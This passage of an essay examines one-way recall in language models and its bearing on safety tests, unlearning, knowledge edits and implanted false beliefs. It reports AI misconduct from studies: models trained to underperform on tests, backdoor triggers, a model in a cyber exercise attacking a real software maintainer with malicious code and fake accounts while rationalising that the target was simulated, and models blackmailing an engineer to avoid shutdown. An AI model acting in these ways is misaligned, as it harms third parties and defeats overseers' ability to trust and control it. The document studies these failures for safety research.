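A model's report that it underperforms on purpose also needs checking. The UK AI Security Institute had trained two models to do badly on tests deliberately. With Shenoy and colleagues' adapter attached, 33.0 per cent of these models' answers described this kind of behaviour, compared with 15.8 per cent of answers from models that did not behave this way. One such answer therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is underperforming on purpose.

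A named trigger is much easier to check than a denial, because the auditor can put the phrase in a prompt and see what happens. A model's guesses are therefore useful as leads, as are phrases found by methods that don't rely on the model's reports. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes one such method. For a model whose trigger was a tag containing the word "deployment", the method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first. None of them set off the backdoor, but they would have shown an auditor where to look. Conversely, Shen and colleagues' code model produced ordinary phrases that nobody had planted but that still made it write vulnerable code.

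## What reversal failures mean for safety tests

Developers, like auditors looking for a backdoor trigger, judge a model by its answers. They test whether it could help someone build a weapon, whether it has lost a fact they tried to remove, and whether it has learned a correction. They often report the result as a single percentage, which depends on how they asked the questions.

### One set of facts, four scores

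Suppose testers ask a model about each of 100 facts in four ways: forward, backward, backward with a choice of answers, and backward with thinking turned on. The invented results below group the facts by which questions the model gets right, ignoring lucky guesses.

| Number of facts | Forward | Backward | Backward, multiple choice | Backward, with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | right | right | right | right |
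| 25 | right | wrong | right | right |
| 15 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| 5 | wrong | right | right | right |
| 5 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| **Score** | **85%** | **45%** | **85%** | **70%** |

The testers could truthfully report a score of 45, 70 or 85 per cent. They get two more scores by comparing the tests fact by fact. The model gets at least one question right for 90 of the facts, and all four right for only 40.

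The bottom row alone doesn't determine these last two numbers. With the same four scores, the model might get at least one question right for 85 to 100 facts, and all four right for 0 to 45. Testers therefore have to record the results for each fact, as Kahana did for word pairs.

For hazardous knowledge, the number that matters is how many facts the model gives in answer to at least one question, because someone who wants a dangerous recipe can reword the question, turn on thinking and try again. In this example, a test with only backward questions would find just half of those facts.

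The number of tries matters too. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded only if a prompt works more than half the time. That threshold is sensible for studying memory, but a hazard test also needs to count rarer successes. A model that produces a fact on one try in 20 has a more than 99 per cent chance of producing it at least once in 100 independent tries.

Success on multiple-choice questions is a less certain sign of danger, because a person who doesn't know the answer can't include it among the options unless they already have a short list of candidates. Failure is not reassuring either, because a model can fail the multiple-choice test on a fact it recalls in the forward direction, as happens with five of the facts in the table.

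For reliability, the most relevant score is closer to "all four". A pharmacist may ask for the active ingredient of a branded drug or for the brand that contains an ingredient, and needs a correct answer both times. If occasional mistakes are tolerable, an average weighted by how often people ask in each direction is fairer. If 90 per cent of questions were forward and 10 per cent backward, the model in the table would be right 81 per cent of the time without thinking. A reliability test should also use the settings that customers will have, because a score with thinking turned on is weak evidence about a product that runs with it off.

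### Whether a removed fact survives in the other direction

Developers sometimes try to remove a fact from a finished model through unlearning, which means training the model further until it stops giving the answer. If a model stores the two directions of a fact separately, as *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* suggests for models trained to fill in blanks, unlearning the forward answer could leave the backward one in place.

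*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) describes a test designed to catch this. It asks about each real fact in three ways:

- A direct question names the topic, such as how many seconds after liftoff the space shuttle Challenger broke apart.
- A reverse question gives the answer and asks for the topic, in this case which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.
- An indirect question hides the topic behind a description, such as "the disaster of January 1986".

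Each fact has three questions with 15 variants each, and under this very strict version of the "at least one" standard, it counts as forgotten only if none of the 45 variants reveals it. If each variant had an independent 2 per cent chance of revealing a fact, about 60 per cent of the facts would count as remembered.

The unlearning step trains on both direct and reverse questions and holds out only indirect questions for testing. Success on the reverse questions would therefore not show that removing a fact in one direction also removes it in the other. To find that out, researchers would have to train on direct questions alone and then test the reverse ones.

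A similar experiment with the order of answer options shows how a narrow test can mislead. In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026), researchers trained models on multiple-choice questions with the options in several orders, but then unlearned the answers using only the original order. Of the questions in a science set that an unlearned model got wrong in the original order, it still got 25 per cent right in every other order tested, compared with 6 per cent for a retrained model used as the standard. Reordering options differs from reversing a fact, but in both cases a tester who repeats the format used for the unlearning will overestimate how much the model has forgotten.

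Testers can also look for hidden knowledge by training the model again. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) compares a model's performance before unlearning, after unlearning, and after brief retraining. If a model scores 80 per cent at first, 20 per cent after unlearning and 75 per cent after a little retraining, its knowledge was probably suppressed more than erased. This test is similar to Ebbinghaus's savings method.

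Retraining on the removed facts restored performance fastest. That result is hard to interpret without a comparison model that never knew the facts, because the retraining also teaches the model those facts again. Retraining on unrelated text restored performance more slowly, but any recovery is better evidence of hidden knowledge, since the text does not contain the answers. A hazard test for a model with public weights should include such retraining, because anyone who downloads the model can do it.

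### Corrections that work from one end

A model might falsely link an innocent man to a famous fraud, and its developer might correct this with a knowledge edit. The model may then answer correctly when asked what the man was convicted of, but still name him when asked who committed the fraud. A correction has to meet the "every cue" standard because the person it protects cannot control which question people ask.

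Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* to measure how often edits to a model carry over to the reverse question. Most of the edits were deliberately false, so that a model could not already know them. For example, they edited a model to say that Paris is the capital of England. They then asked it to name the capital of England, with Paris as the desired answer, and asked whether the capital of England is Paris. They dropped any edit if the model already gave the desired answer to the reverse question before editing.

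The table shows their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

| Editing method | Forward question | Backward question | Backward, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the new fact | 96.4% | 0.3% | 9.4% |
| ROME, which changes selected weights | 98.7% | 0.2% | 34.9% |
| AlphaEdit, also selected weights | 98.5% | 0.9% | 30.2% |
| WISE, which stores edits in an added memory | 98.6% | 4.1% | 41.2% |
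| IKE, which puts the new fact and examples in the prompt | 98.0% | 51.8% | 76.8% |

The backward question is harder here than in the celebrity experiment because the model was trained on many statements that London is the capital of England, and the edit did not change what it learned from them. Competition from this older fact could explain the wrong answers. But Xu and colleagues also found that most methods left the probability of the desired answer unchanged or lowered it, which the competition could not explain. Only putting the new fact in the prompt clearly raised that probability.

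The yes-or-no scores are less encouraging than they look. As in other recognition tests, the model can answer the question using only a forward link. The desired answer was also "yes" every time, so an edit that made the model more inclined to agree would raise the score without teaching it anything about Paris. Testing the model on a matching set of false statements would reveal such a bias.

Even with the new fact in the prompt, this model answered only about half the backward questions as desired, whereas GPT-3 had reversed nearly every fact about invented celebrities in its prompt. Xu and colleagues examined 1,000 of the answers and found that in most of the failures, the model had reverted to the original fact. GPT-3 could not have made this error in the celebrity test, because the invented celebrities had no original facts.

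Kim and colleagues found that editing a fact in some models also changes its reverse. They edited 50 facts, one at a time, in each of the small models they had trained on invented families. Each edit gave a woman a different husband. A consistent model should then also identify her as the new husband's wife and him as her children's father. Nearly all the direct edits worked. The related facts usually changed too in the models that had learned to reverse family relations, but almost never in the others.

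How far an edit spread depended closely on how the model had organised its facts. Kim and colleagues described each relation by a matrix, and the accuracy of that description accounted for 94 per cent of the variation between models in how far edits spread. This suggests better editing methods will not be enough if the model stores its facts as a loose collection. But the evidence comes from tidy families in small models, and the researchers have not checked whether large commercial models have the same structure.

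### Beliefs implanted by synthetic documents

Researchers can also add knowledge to a model by training it on thousands of documents that another model wrote as if a claim were true. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* compares this method with a cheaper one.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used the standard method to train 25 models, each on 10,000 documents about one false fact, including news articles, textbook passages and scripts. The researchers also trained a model, using only a few hundred documents per claim, to accept whatever claims appeared inside a special tag at the start of the prompt. This worked better than telling the original model the claim. But the belief was weaker than one implanted by the standard method, and the model abandoned it when a user argued against it over several turns.

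A model can easily use a belief implanted through the prompt in either direction, but a determined user can talk the model out of it. Training the belief into the weights makes it hold up better under argument, but the model may then recall it only in the order the documents used. A set of 10,000 varied documents will often contain both orders by accident, so a reversal failure is less likely than with Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities. To test whether the method itself creates a two-way belief, a tester would have to filter the documents so that, for instance, a treaty's name always came before its date.

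Training on synthetic documents can implant a belief even when the model recognises the documents as artificial. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that a Llama model, when asked before this training, rated the documents on many subjects as highly artificial, often nearly as artificial as documents that opened with a warning that they were synthetic. Training on them still changed the model's beliefs.

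### An attack that the model called harmful

A model can also fail to use what it knows when it decides how to act. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model instead targeted a real software maintainer unconnected to the exercise. It submitted malicious code to the maintainer's project and created fake accounts to press for the code's acceptance. No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of the 43 runs.

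During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a "persona", which suggests that the model did not know it was attacking a real person. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation. On a long task, a model periodically replaces the record of its earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real human or that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools that could not reach anyone, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

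With about four of the 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. With all 16, it still continued the attack in each of 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs.

A reversal failure cannot explain this, because the relevant facts were in the model's context and a direct question brought them out. But a broader failure of recall still could. A question about harm supplies the idea of harm, much as a multiple-choice question supplies the answer, while a model in the middle of a task has to recall it without that cue. Across the models that attacked, only 11 to 57 per cent of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The drop from 25 attacks to three could mean that the heading cued an inference the model already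 had the information to make, or it could equally mean that the model followed an order.

Other results fit the recall explanation less well. In many runs the model did think about harm and attacked anyway, often after arguing that the target was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument they considered plainly invalid. In 90 per cent of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which real programmers often have too. In 12 per cent, it treated the 2026 date as a sign of simulation. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that let the attack go ahead. The model also said more often that the maintainer was simulated as the task continued, despite the 16 clarifications.

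The researchers call this a form of motivated reasoning and suspect that training had rewarded models for completing tasks. The one-sidedness of the arguments is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it seems, because the maintainer was a real person and arguments for a true conclusion are less likely to be invalid. A fair comparison would include an exercise with a simulated maintainer. The drift during the task is stronger evidence, because a model that had merely failed to think of the danger would have no reason to become more confident that there was none.

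The gap between a model's answers and its actions also depends on the question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, three of them showed a clear gap.

In a wider test with 100 simulated exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and the six other models in 8 per cent or fewer. When Mythos 5 did not attack, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles. Astra's was mostly about an attack being harmful or out of bounds, yet it attacked far more often than several models did. So awareness of a rule is not enough to predict that a model will follow it. These rates call for some caution because Astra usually wrote that its tools were returning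 fabricated results, and newer Anthropic models more often suspected that their alignment was being tested.

### The case that recall matters

A model can learn a rule in one order and need it in the other. For example, a model trained on a document that says "The privacy rule forbids sending medical records to outsiders" should be able to answer "What does the privacy rule forbid?" But when a user asks it to email a patient's file, the model has to recall the rule from the situation. The best evidence that this recall could fail is Berglund and colleagues' experiment with instructions, in which models rarely followed an instruction learned in training if the instruction had mentioned the answer before the question.

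*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found signs that safety training in commercial models also depends on cues. The study used fictional dilemmas in which a model can, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had another name. Its safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools, while the dilemmas required it to use them. Models improved faster when tool descriptions were added to the training conversations, even though the tools were useless for the requests.

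They also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs that behave well. With a large set of these, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. Models that recalled the constitution better also did better on open-ended questions about values and on the blackmail test. If recalling a principle helps a model act on it, then being able to recall the principle in only one direction is a safety problem.

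More training documents could also have produced that correlation by improving recall and conduct separately. Kutasov and colleagues report that later reinforcement learning improved recall of the constitution without improving the scores on open-ended questions.

### The case that it is a side issue

Another of their experiments counts against recall as the main problem. If Claude misbehaved because the situation failed to bring the right action to mind, training it on the right action in very similar situations should have helped a lot. Kutasov and colleagues trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 such examples, and its misconduct rate fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. The situations were of the same kind both times, so a missing cue cannot explain the difference.

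The training did not need to resemble the test. In another set of examples, the model advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma, but had no tools and no choice of its own to make. Training on three million tokens of this advice reduced misconduct to about 1 per cent, as did training on 85 million tokens of the examples that resembled the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. It applied what it had learned from giving advice to its own decisions, which is a much bigger step than inferring "B is A" from "A is B".

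These experiments used older models and a limited set of dilemmas, and the explanations in the examples may have helped for reasons unrelated to understanding. Still, they and the AISI results make it unlikely that one-way recall is a major cause of the misconduct seen so far. Mythos 5 had the relevant facts in its context, and Sonnet 4 improved most when its training changed how it reasoned about a choice.

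One-way recall is a more plausible cause of trouble with specific rules, such as a company's policy on medical records, than with general principles like "don't blackmail people." A specific rule may appear in only a few documents, always in the same order relative to the situation it covers, while general principles appear in countless stories and arguments, in varying order. To measure the risk, researchers could repeat Berglund and colleagues' instruction experiment with safety rules. They would train one model on documents that name the rule before the situation and another on documents that describe the situation first, then put both in that situation with thinking on and off. If the two models broke the rule equally often, the order within the documents would not matter for conduct, even if it affected how well the models answered questions about the rules.
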